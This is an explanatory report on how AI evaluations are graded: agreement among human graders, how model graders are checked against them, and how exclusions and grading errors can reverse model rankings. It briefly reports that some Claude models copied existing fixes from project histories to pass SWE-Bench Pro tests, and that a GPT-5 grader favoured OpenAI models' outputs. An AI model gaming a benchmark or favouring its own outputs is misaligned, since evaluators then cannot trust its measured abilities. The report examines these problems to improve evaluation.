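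Checking graders' accuracy requires answers with trusted labels. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, notes that such labels are rarely available, and that if they existed for all the data, nobody would need graders. An evaluator can still ask specialists to label a small sample of answers and mix it in with the rest.

Marston and colleagues point out that a model can match the specialists' labels for the wrong reason, for example by reacting to a keyword. The sample should therefore include harmful answers that avoid the obvious words and safe answers that contain them.

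Agreement can be low even when no grader has made a mistake. Menzner and Leidner note that on subjective questions, disagreement can reflect differences in interpretation. If two careful graders disagree about whether a joke is offensive, more training might make their labels match, but it would also hide that people see the joke differently.

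## How far human graders agree, and how model graders are checked against them

Expert graders who work separately often disagree about AI answers. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 report weak to nearly perfect agreement, depending on the task, the graders and the coefficient used to measure agreement. Evaluators use human agreement as the standard for model graders, so a model grader is easier to approve when human agreement is weak.

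### Agreement between people in six evaluations

In *GDPval*, three professionals from the relevant occupation compared each piece of model work with a human expert's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, physicians decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians.

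Kumar and colleagues had three communication experts rate 200 conversations in which one person responds to another's troubles. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners graded the same 15 essay answers to Thai bar exam questions. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), trained raters scored 60 sentences in which a model interpreted a remark from an interview with a teacher.

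The sixth evaluation is about safety. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) adapted published case descriptions into messages from users with psychosis. Two people then checked 64 model replies against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion.

| What people judged | Graders per answer | Scale | Measure | Agreement |
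|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work | 3 professionals | Win, tie or loss | Percent agreement, with half credit if only one grader calls a tie | 70.8% |
| Health answers | Usually 2 physicians | Met or not met | Share of cases without disagreement | 77.5% |
| Empathic replies | 3 communication experts | 3 to 7 points | Weighted kappa (quadratic) | Median 0.58, range 0.11 to 0.84 |
| Bar exam essays | 3 examiners | 0 to 10 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.36 |
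| Interpretations of interviews | 3 of 4 trained raters | 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation, single rater | 0.492 to 0.545 |
| Replies to users with psychosis | 2 raters without clinical training | Yes or no | Cohen's kappa | 0.80 |

These figures can't be ranked against each other, because the 77.5% for health answers includes agreement by chance, unlike the 0.80 for psychosis. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians labeling at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting for this gives a kappa a little under 0.4.

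*GDPval* doesn't correct for chance either, on the grounds that the usual coefficients apply less directly to its ordered scores. However, weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered scores. If the experts preferred the model half the time and never called a tie, chance agreement would be 50%, and 70.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42.

The bar examiners' alpha is based on only 15 essays, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.09 to 0.71. The interview figures may be too high, because Han, Shin and colleagues used the consistency form of the intraclass correlation, which ignores differences in strictness between raters, even though their three raters changed from item to item.

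### Why agreement varies

People agree more when a criterion refers to something visible in the text. The experts in the empathy study had a median kappa of 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.76 on whether it tried to explore the other person's feelings, but 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of those feelings.

Agreement also depends on the answers being graded. Physicians in the HealthBench data mostly agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree on borderline ones. In *GDPval*, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's.

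Graders can agree more on some models' answers than on others', even on the same test. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 matched decisions about answers from 11 models. It measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the graders' F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Graders who assign labels at random in the same proportions get about 0.5. If both graders use "met" equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) ÷ 2, so a macro-F1 of 0.6 corresponds to a kappa of 0.2. Macro-F1 fell below 0.6 in only 5.3–6.5% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement measured on one model's answers may therefore poorly predict agreement on another's.

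The rating scale has a smaller effect. Li and colleagues had 12 people and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on a scale of 0–5, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The best scale varied by task. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0–10 gave the highest agreement.

Turning a scale into a yes-or-no verdict can affect measured agreement much more. On one seven-point question in the empathy study, the F1 score between an expert and the crowdworkers ranged from 45% to 95%, depending on where Kumar and colleagues split the scale.

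Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with each other. Kumar and colleagues give the median kappa as 0.33 in one place and 0.20 in another, but their question-by-question results support 0.33. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap, and crowdworkers with an hour of training also fell short of the experts.

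Longer preparation might improve agreement more. Reese and colleagues practised on three sets of replies and reworded the criteria that produced poor agreement, then measured a kappa of 0.80. Akarajaradwong and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted to know how examiners differ without being aligned first. Comparing the two results doesn't show how much practice helps, because the tasks, scales and coefficients all differ.

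Rewording a criterion until raters agree on how to apply it doesn't make it a good criterion. One of the psychosis criteria treats any challenge to a delusion as a fault, and two raters can apply that rule consistently whether or not most clinicians would accept it.

### Turning several ratings into one label

Evaluators usually need one label per answer. They can take the majority label, average the ratings or use adjudication, in which another person or the graders themselves review the answer and decide on a label.

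The Thai exam shows how much this choice can matter. Under the grading regulation, a correct answer scores 7–8 if its reasoning is good and 0–1 if its reasoning is unusable. The regulation doesn't cover a correct answer that leaves out the decisive section of the law. Three of the 15 essays did exactly that:

| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
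| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

For the first essay, the average of 5.3 falls in the regulation's band for "acceptable" reasoning, which none of the examiners chose. Using the median keeps B and C's view and drops A's. An adjudicator could side with either view, and the published score would look as certain as one on which all three had agreed.

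In *GDPval*, a score of 0.5 for a piece of work could mean that all three experts called it a tie, which suggests that the model's and the human's work were similar in quality. It could also mean that one expert preferred the model's work, one preferred the human's and one called it a tie, which suggests that the experts value different things.

In the interview study, the intraclass correlation was 0.492–0.545 for a single rater and 0.744–0.782 for the average of three raters' scores. A researcher who reuses the method with one rater should expect the lower figures.

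The two raters in the psychosis study settled their disagreements by reviewing each case together. This works well if one rater missed a sentence, but if they read the criterion differently, the more confident person may prevail. Readers can tell which happened only if the evaluator publishes the original ratings and the reasons for any change. Akarajaradwong and colleagues released all the examiners' scores and comments along with the essays.

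### Comparing a model grader with people

To check a model grader, evaluators have it grade answers that people have already graded. They can compare its verdicts with each person's or with a final label that combines several people's ratings. Agreement with a final label is usually higher, so the human agreement rate used as the standard has to be measured the same way as the model's.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, gives both kinds of figure. Two physicians judged each case, and a further review settled their disagreements:

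| Comparison | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Physician A with physician B | 0.756 |
| Physician A with the final labels | 0.858 |
| Physician B with the final labels | 0.898 |

Arithmetic explains most of the difference. The final label normally matches both physicians on the 75.6% of items where they agreed, but it can match only one of them on the other 24.4%. If it matches each physician on half of those disputed items, each will match the final labels on 87.8% of all items, and the two macro-F1 figures average 0.878.

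*JHealthBench-L* uses 0.756 as its reference line. A model grader that scored 0.80 against the final labels would be above that line but below both physicians.

The physicians have an advantage because they helped set the final labels. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) removes this advantage by comparing each of three senior physicians with a reference based on the other two. If those two disagree, a fourth physician decides.

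This benchmark accepts its model grader if the grader's macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. The second condition is too lenient for small samples, because having fewer answers widens the interval and makes a mediocre grader more likely to pass.

Two of the earlier studies look less favourable to models after a similar adjustment. In the psychosis study, the human raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other. If each rater prevailed in half of the disagreements, each would have a kappa of about 0.90 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

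In the empathy study, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the median rating of all three experts. Because that median rating is more reliable than any one expert's, a fourth expert as reliable as the first three should agree with it more closely, at about 0.68 if we treat weighted kappa as a correlation. The model was therefore close to expert level but probably below it.

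*GDPval* measures how often both human experts and its model grader agree with individual experts, so the two rates are directly comparable. The model grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, though the paper describes it as only 5% below them.

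The grader, which runs on GPT-5, also agreed less with experts when it judged work by capable OpenAI models. The paper links this to evidence that models favour their own responses. Someone comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's would miss the problem if they saw only the average agreement over all models.

OpenAI left 12 of the 220 tasks out of this check because the grader often couldn't grade them or was likely to grade them unreliably. Some need internet access, for example, and others need programming languages the grader can't run. The exclusion is sensible, but the 65.7% applies only to the other 208 tasks.

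Human and model agreement should also be measured on the same answers, because some answers are much easier to agree on. *LiveMedBench* (2026) does this by having two physicians and its model grader judge the same 50 randomly chosen cases. *JHealthBench-L* also tested model graders on 52 of the original English HealthBench cases. The models' macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.667–0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians. HealthBench's own grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 on the full data. Comparing 0.709 with 0.728 would make the gap look smaller than it was on the shared cases, although some of that difference may come from using different models as graders.

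Even on the same answers, the choice of measure can decide who appears to do better. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, had two experts rate each of 45 long research reports, then compared five model graders with them:

| Measure | Two experts | Model graders and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.74 | 0.71 |

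Pairwise agreement usually means how often two graders rank a pair of reports in the same order. The models did better than the experts on this measure and worse on the other two. A developer who published only the first row could claim that models outperform people.

A model grader can also match people on one set of answers and still be unstable. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, recommend testing a grader's consistency before comparing it with people. They vary the grading prompt with typos, line breaks and synonyms, none of which should affect the scores. They also check that the scores reflect differences in answer quality more than measurement error. A grader must pass both tests before the comparison.

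The second test matters because a grader can be consistent without being useful. In the interview study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 59 of the 60 interpretations the highest possible mark for coherence, so its coherence marks can't separate good interpretations from bad ones.

### When the human labels are unreliable

Evaluators often conclude that a model grader is as good as a person because it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. That agreement is weak evidence when the human graders are unreliable.

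Imagine two people who each give the correct yes-or-no verdict 75% of the time and make mistakes independently. They will agree on 62.5% of answers. Three very different model graders could all match or beat that figure:

| Model grader | Accuracy | Agreement with each person |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 75% |
| As accurate as the people, with independent mistakes | 75% | 62.5% |
| Wrong whenever either person is wrong | 56.25% | 81.25% |

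The least accurate of the three graders has the highest agreement because it repeats both people's mistakes, so an evaluator who chose by agreement would pick it. This case is extreme, but models and people may well be misled by the same answers.

Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement in HealthBench ranges from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model grader. They also cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which a panel of models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. These results suggest that replacing a physician with models might not increase disagreement, but neither shows that the models' verdicts are medically correct.

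The claim is stronger for criteria that people agree on. Across the 21 empathy questions, the model tended to agree more with the experts where the experts agreed more with each other (correlation 0.67). In the psychosis study, a majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.97 with the human consensus on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion. An evaluator could reasonably use those models for the first criterion and human graders for the second.

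Agreement between several model graders doesn't solve the problem either, because models can make the same mistakes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models grade the Thai essays. On the three contested ones, 22 models gave an average score of at least 5, and three averaged between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano averaged less than 3, and it agreed with examiner A on just two of the three essays.

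The paper counts all 22 as following B and C, although only 16 had averages within those examiners' range of 6–8. Still, no model consistently took A's view. If A's reading of the regulation is correct, nearly all the models were wrong, and adding more of them to the panel would only have made the wrong score look more certain.

The common practice of choosing the model grader that agrees most with a panel of examiners makes this worse. If two of three examiners share a view, a model whose grades reflect that view will usually agree better with the panel, so this practice tends to exclude models whose grades reflect the minority view.

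Models don't always agree with each other more than people do. On summaries of news articles, Li and colleagues found a panel reliability of 0.93 for the 12 people and 0.57 for the six models, although the larger panel had an advantage. Models can also agree more with people while agreeing less with each other. When Han, Kim and colleagues told their model graders which aspects of a report to assess, pairwise agreement with the experts rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but alpha between the models fell from 0.46 to 0.32. Adding task-specific guidance from experts and a detailed rubric raised pairwise agreement to 0.84 and alpha to 0.55.

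In the psychosis study, a majority vote of three models agreed with the consensus slightly less (kappa of 0.74) than the best single model did (0.75).

Reading individual verdicts can reveal a systematic error that an agreement coefficient would not show. In one interview, the speaker exclaimed that something was "a lot", and a model interpreted this as astonishment. Human raters gave that interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5. The model grader gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly stated any astonishment. It also gave full marks to some interpretations that stayed close to the topic but that people found empty. More graders of the same kind would probably repeat both errors.

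### Removing contested answers and outlying graders

An evaluator can raise agreement by dropping the answers that graders dispute or the grader who disagrees with the others. The Thai study reports both as checks on its main result:

| Ratings included | Alpha between examiners | Alpha between three leading models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 essays | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Without the three contested essays | 0.73 | 0.79 |
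| Without examiner A | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The models look far more consistent than the examiners on the full set. Without the three contested essays, the gap shrinks to 0.06, which is too small to mean much with the remaining 12 essays. The examiners had an alpha of −0.34 on the five essays for the question that produced the dispute. On the other two questions combined, the examiners and the models both had an alpha of 0.75.

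This is a good use of exclusions because it shows where the disagreement comes from and also reports the original values. Readers who saw only 0.73 against 0.79 would not learn that qualified examiners can differ by six or seven points out of ten on a correct answer, while 0.36 against 0.77 alone would wrongly suggest that examiners are inconsistent in general.

Removing examiner A produces almost the same alpha as removing the contested essays, but it also means the evaluator has decided, in favour of B and C, how to grade an answer that omits the decisive law. Removing the essays leaves that question open. It would be better for the exam authority to settle the rule and for all three examiners to grade the essays again.

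Removing outliers from a large pool of graders may achieve very little. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians in the HealthBench data as outliers, but discarding their ratings lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points, from 22.5%. Physicians' general strictness accounts for just 2.4% of the variation in the labels, so this exclusion could remove little of the disagreement. In the Thai study, by contrast, examiner A supplied a third of all the ratings.

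Dropping the 22.5% of disputed HealthBench cases would raise agreement to 100%, but the physicians would be no better at grading.

It is reasonable to exclude graders who click through without reading, because they add only errors. Disagreement with the majority is a poor way to identify them, though, because careful graders with a minority view also disagree. It is safer to mix in some answers with well-established labels and set a pass mark before grading starts. OpenAI did something similar for SWE-bench Verified when it tested developers on 50 tasks that its own engineers had labelled.

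### Disagreement as noise or as information

Researchers differ on whether evaluators should try to eliminate disagreement among graders, and one side treats it as noise. Borgohain and Mariathas draw on work by Kahneman and colleagues, who divide unwanted variation in professional judgment into several parts. Some people are stricter than others on every case, some react differently to particular cases, and the same person may judge a case differently on another day. On this view, a patient's or exam candidate's result shouldn't depend on who assessed them, so evaluators should train graders, average their ratings and correct their mistakes.

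Other researchers treat some disagreement between graders as information. Plank, whom Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite, argued in 2022 that researchers should model legitimate disagreement between qualified people instead of averaging it away. Graders may disagree because a question is ambiguous, the instructions have a gap, or the graders have different values. If the evaluator replaces their disagreement with a single label, readers can't see it, and developers may train models to satisfy only the majority.

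The Thai essays support the second view. All three examiners accepted that the contested answers were correct, but they disagreed about how to classify reasoning that left out the decisive law. The regulation allowed either reading, so more careful grading would not have removed the disagreement.

The HealthBench data are harder to interpret because the analysis can't separate real differences of opinion about particular answers from random mistakes. Together, these make up the 81.8% of the variation in the labels that remains after accounting for the physician and the criterion.

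Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context. If physicians would otherwise disagree on 20% of cases, that increase would raise disagreement to about 39%. The odds barely changed (1.01 times) when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that an answer should express uncertainty, even if they don't know which treatment is best.

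Adding the missing context would therefore probably reduce disagreement more than removing medically uncertain questions would. But it wouldn't eliminate disagreement, because missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation in it.

A direct way to separate noise from differences of opinion is to have the same people grade some answers again a few weeks later, without seeing their first ratings. If a grader's verdict changes, at least part of the disagreement is noise, and averaging more ratings will help. If graders who disagreed each give the same verdict as before, they probably hold different views or read the instructions differently. Their written reasons can then show whether one of them made a factual mistake, the instructions need rewriting, or they disagree about values.

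When graders disagree about values, the evaluator has to choose whose judgment should count. In the empathy study, some of the people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel. On the six questions that allowed the comparison, the crowdworkers' ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with theirs, and the experts' had 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect a tendency in both groups to rate generously. But if a developer wants to know whether users feel understood, high agreement between experts isn't enough, because the experts may be consistently measuring something else.

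## How exclusions and grading errors change model comparisons

People mostly use evaluation scores to decide which of two models is better. Some exclusions and grading errors change both scores without affecting that decision, while others make the worse model score higher.

### When leaving out items reverses a ranking

Suppose an evaluator drops the same items for models A and B. Let e be the share of items dropped, and let the gap be A's score minus B's. Then:

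full gap = (1 − e) × gap on kept items + e × gap on dropped items

For example, model A solves 70 of 100 items and model B solves 68, so A leads by two points. The evaluator then drops ten items, of which A solved eight and B two. A now has 62 of 90 (68.9%) and B has 66 of 90 (73.3%), so B leads by 4.4 points. The original gap is the weighted average of the gaps on the kept and dropped items: 0.9 × (−4.4) + 0.1 × 60 ≈ 2.

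A's lead becomes a deficit when e × the gap on the dropped items is larger than the full gap. Here, A led by two items overall but by six on the dropped items, so B led by four on the rest. The difficulty of the dropped items doesn't matter in itself. If the evaluator had instead dropped ten items that neither model solved, A's lead would have grown slightly, to 2.2 points.

Each excluded item can change the lead between two models by at most one item, so a lead larger than the number of excluded items can't be reversed by including them. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so a model that leads by 17 tasks on the other 484 would also lead on all 500. A model that leads by ten tasks would probably still lead on all 500, but it could fall behind if the other model did much better on the excluded tasks.

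Models with nearly equal scores can be good at different things, so excluding one kind of question can easily reverse their order. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compare two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on 5,761 reasoning questions. OpenBuddy got only seven more right. It did better on the 250 questions about the order of adjectives, while Smaug did better on a set of 250 logic puzzles. If OpenBuddy got at least eight more of the adjective questions right than Smaug did, excluding those questions would put Smaug ahead.

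The position of the correct answer can also affect how models compare. Luo and colleagues found two versions of Mistral 7B that differed by 17 correct answers overall. On a task about humorous names, one version did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. A filter that happens to remove questions with one answer, as the filter on POPE may have done, could therefore change the ranking.

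### When each model loses different items

If timeouts or refusals remove different items for each model, the scores can differ even when both models would solve exactly the same questions.

Suppose models A and B would both solve the same 70 of 100 questions. A times out on ten questions it would have failed, and a server fault deletes B's answers to ten it would have solved. If the evaluator excludes the missing answers, A scores 70 out of 90 (77.8%) and B scores 60 out of 90 (66.7%). On the 80 questions that both models answered, each solves 60, or 75%.

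The error in each model's score is:

score on kept items − full score = e × (score on kept items − score on dropped items)

This comes to +7.8 points for A and −3.3 for B, which together create a gap of 11.1 points between two equally good models.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares scoring models on different questions to giving them different school exams. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that we can still test the difference between models that answered different random subsets of the questions. But timeouts and refusals rarely remove questions at random.

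### Grading errors that are equal for both models

Grading errors can also change a comparison when no items are missing. The formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use for attack success works for any pass-or-fail score:

observed rate = true rate × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − true rate) × share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time will score 64.5%, and one that is right 60% of the time will score 56%. The true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.5 points.

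When the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the measured gap between the models is smaller than the true gap. It equals the true gap times 0.85, which is the difference here between the share of correct answers the grader accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. The models stay in the same order as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, and detecting it takes about 38% more questions.

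Real graders can be much worse. The company Datacurve checked 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, running each of ten model configurations three times per task. VentureBeat reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At those rates, a true gap of 10 points between two models' success rates would appear as about 6.8 points.

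VentureBeat also gives an overall error rate of 32%, but an overall rate can't be higher than both of the rates that make it up. The figures are consistent if 24% and 8.5% are shares of all runs. In that case, if half of the runs passed the tests, the tests rejected about 37% of correct solutions and accepted about 25% of wrong ones, and a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as about four. For DeepSWE, the corresponding errors were 1.1% and 0.3%, which would barely change a gap. However, Datacurve was comparing its own benchmark with a competitor's and used a model to judge which solutions were correct.

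### Grading errors that favour one model

Errors that differ between models can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model grader favours A's writing style, so it accepts more of A's answers, both correct and wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 66% |
| Correct answers accepted | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15% | 5% |
| Observed rate | 63.0% | 61.1% |

B is actually six points better than A, but A appears to lead by about two points. Adding more questions would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

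Automatic tests can also favour one model over another. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted solutions that Claude models had copied, which is a grading error if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can work out a repair. Datacurve found no copying by GPT models, so those models gained nothing from this error.

An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (observed rate − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

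For model A, this is (63% − 15%) ÷ 80%, or 60%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds a judge's error rates into the estimate and lets those rates vary between groups of answers.

To find a grader's error rates, people have to label a sample of each model's answers. If a grader accepts 95% of one model's correct answers and 85% of another's, detecting that difference would take at least 70 correct answers from each model. Datacurve reviewed about 90 runs per model on each benchmark, but they came from only 30 tasks, so they provide less information than runs on 90 separate tasks would.

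### Comparing models question by question

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them on each one. This is called a paired comparison. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't contribute to the gap. If A alone solves a questions and B alone solves b questions, out of n in total:

gap = (a − b) ÷ n

standard error = √(a + b − (a − b)² ÷ n) ÷ n

In the example with 70 and 68 correct answers, suppose A alone solved ten questions and B alone solved eight. The gap is two points. Comparing the models question by question gives a standard error of 4.2 and a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 10. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 6.5 and an interval from −11 to 15. The paired comparison is more precise because models tend to fail the same questions.

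Wang finds that for two typical models scoring about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference must be 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Using a paired comparison and averaging many answers to each question lowers the threshold to 2–4 points.

Readers comparing two models often have only their published scores. Wang found that for many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models tested on the same questions is about the same as that of a single score, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. On SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, two models that score around 80% must differ by about 3.5 points for us to rule out chance at the usual 95% confidence level.

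Confidence intervals are too narrow if they are calculated as if related questions were independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 for one model when treating every question as separate, and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. Comparing many models can also produce false differences. Ten equally good models make 45 pairs, and about two would appear to differ by chance at the 5% level. The software library *evalci* (2026) can adjust for both related questions and multiple comparisons.

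### What a confidence interval leaves out

A standard error calculated on the kept items doesn't account for the choice of exclusions. In the 100-item example, suppose A alone solved eight of the ten dropped questions and B alone solved the other two. Dropping them moves the gap between the models by 6.4 points. It also makes the result look more precise, lowering the standard error from 4.2 to 3.1 points, because the models disagreed most on those questions.

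With ten times as many questions in the same proportions, B's lead after the exclusion would have a 95% interval of 2.5 to 6.4 points. The evaluator would report a statistically significant lead for B, even though B did worse on the full set.

Exclusions also change what the score measures. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. If a filter removes most of the advanced biology questions, the remaining questions no longer represent the same population, and the usual interval doesn't account for that change.

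Most published intervals also ignore the choice of grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula that includes questions, graders, prompts and repeated runs. Keeping only the questions and graders, it becomes:

variance of score = question variance ÷ N + grader variance ÷ M + question-by-grader variance ÷ (N × M)

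Here N is the number of questions and M is the number of graders. The last term covers graders who are strict on some questions but lenient on others. Suppose a model scores 70%, graders' overall strictness varies with a standard deviation of three points, and the last term is negligible:

| Questions | Graders | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Grader choice ignored | 2.0 points |
| 500 | 1 | 3.6 points |
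| 5,000 | 1 | 3.1 points |
| 500 | 3 | 2.7 points |

Adding two graders reduces the uncertainty in an average score more than adding 4,500 questions does. Messing tested three model graders on 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and differences between items in the same category accounted for 20.8%. In this test and one on political ideology, standard errors that ignored these sources of variation were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

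Those percentages apply to each model's score, not to the gap between two models' scores. A strict grader lowers both scores, so much of the effect cancels out in the gap. A grader's tendency to favour one model doesn't cancel out, and Messing acknowledges that the method doesn't yet measure it. Evaluators can check for it by calculating the gap separately for each grader.

Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for 17 models. The published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs on the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. No pair was separated when the intervals also included uncertainty from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent. Models further apart in the ranking may still differ.

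An exclusion can also change the estimate of uncertainty. Messing tested several versions of a prompt for multiple-choice questions and found that the wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. That figure excludes one prompt that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Including that prompt and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the figure to 70%. Excluding a faulty prompt is reasonable, and because Messing discloses the effect, readers can judge the exclusion for themselves.

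### The June 2026 change to a coding index

Artificial Analysis' index ranks coding agents by their average score on three equally weighted benchmarks. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that the index launched in May 2026 with a version of SWE-Bench Pro as one of the three, and that DeepSWE replaced that benchmark in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that SWE-Bench Pro was replaced because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

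The change reordered the leading systems. The earlier scores below come from Amplifying's *Compare Coding Agents*, and the later ones from The Decoder:

| System | With SWE-Bench Pro | With DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 77.2 | 73 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 65.3 | 76 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | Not given | 77 |

Opus 4.8 went from leading GPT-5.5 by about 12 points to trailing it by three. When an evaluator replaces one benchmark in an index:

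new gap = old gap + weight × (gap on new benchmark − gap on old benchmark)

Each benchmark had a weight of one-third, so a 15-point change in the index means the gap between the two systems was about 45 points different on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

Copying was a good reason to drop the benchmark, but it probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. If Opus 4.8 had copied a quarter of its passes, the highest rate Datacurve found for any model, removing them would have lowered its SWE-Bench Pro score by at most 25 points and its index score by at most about eight. It would still have led the index by about four points.

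The rest of the change could come from tests that unfairly rejected GPT-5.5's solutions. OpenAI's audit later found many overly strict tests, but it doesn't show that those tests hurt GPT-5.5 more than other models. DeepSWE also uses larger tasks, with reference solutions that add an average of 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro. The new ranking may therefore be fairer, or it may partly reflect that GPT-5.5 is better at larger tasks.

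In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE in turn. By November, it had revised the index seven times and had changed or replaced all three original components. An agent's May and November scores therefore come from different tests.

### Why other rankings held

Correcting a benchmark often leaves its model ranking almost unchanged. When Datacurve repaired DeepSWE's software environments and removed unreliable tests, the models' order stayed close to the original (*DeepSWE v1.1*, 2026). Models also ranked in a similar order after Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems.

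FrontierMath changed a larger share of its problems than the coding index did of its total weight, so the size of a correction doesn't explain why some rankings hold. Whether the correction affects models differently matters more. A wrong stored answer in FrontierMath counted against any model that solved the problem, much like a grader with equal error rates across models. By contrast, copying on SWE-Bench Pro had helped Claude models but not GPT models, and the replacement benchmark tested different work.

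Whether models change places also depends on how far apart their scores are. In the automated audit of SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, but some closely matched systems lower down did not. Even when the overall order is stable, neighbouring models can be too close to rank. On DeepSWE v1.1, for example, Fable 5 scored 70% ± 4 points and GPT-5.5 scored 67% ± 6 points.

### A sensitivity analysis step by step

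Evaluators should choose the alternative rules for a sensitivity analysis before seeing the results, and report the outcome under all of them.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. Model A answers 480 and gets 372 right, and model B answers 490 and gets 367 right. Five questions are missing for both models. The published scores exclude missing answers, so A leads by 77.5% to 74.9%. The evaluator then takes four steps:

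1. Put all the excluded items back and count missing answers as failures.
2. Compare the models on the 475 questions that both answered, and calculate a paired confidence interval.
3. Calculate the worst case for the leader, in which A would have failed every question it is missing and B would have passed every question it is missing.
4. Have a different grader mark both models' answers to the common questions.

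The results might look like this:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 77.5% | 74.9% | A by 2.6 points |
| All items | 74.4% | 73.4% | A by 1.0 |
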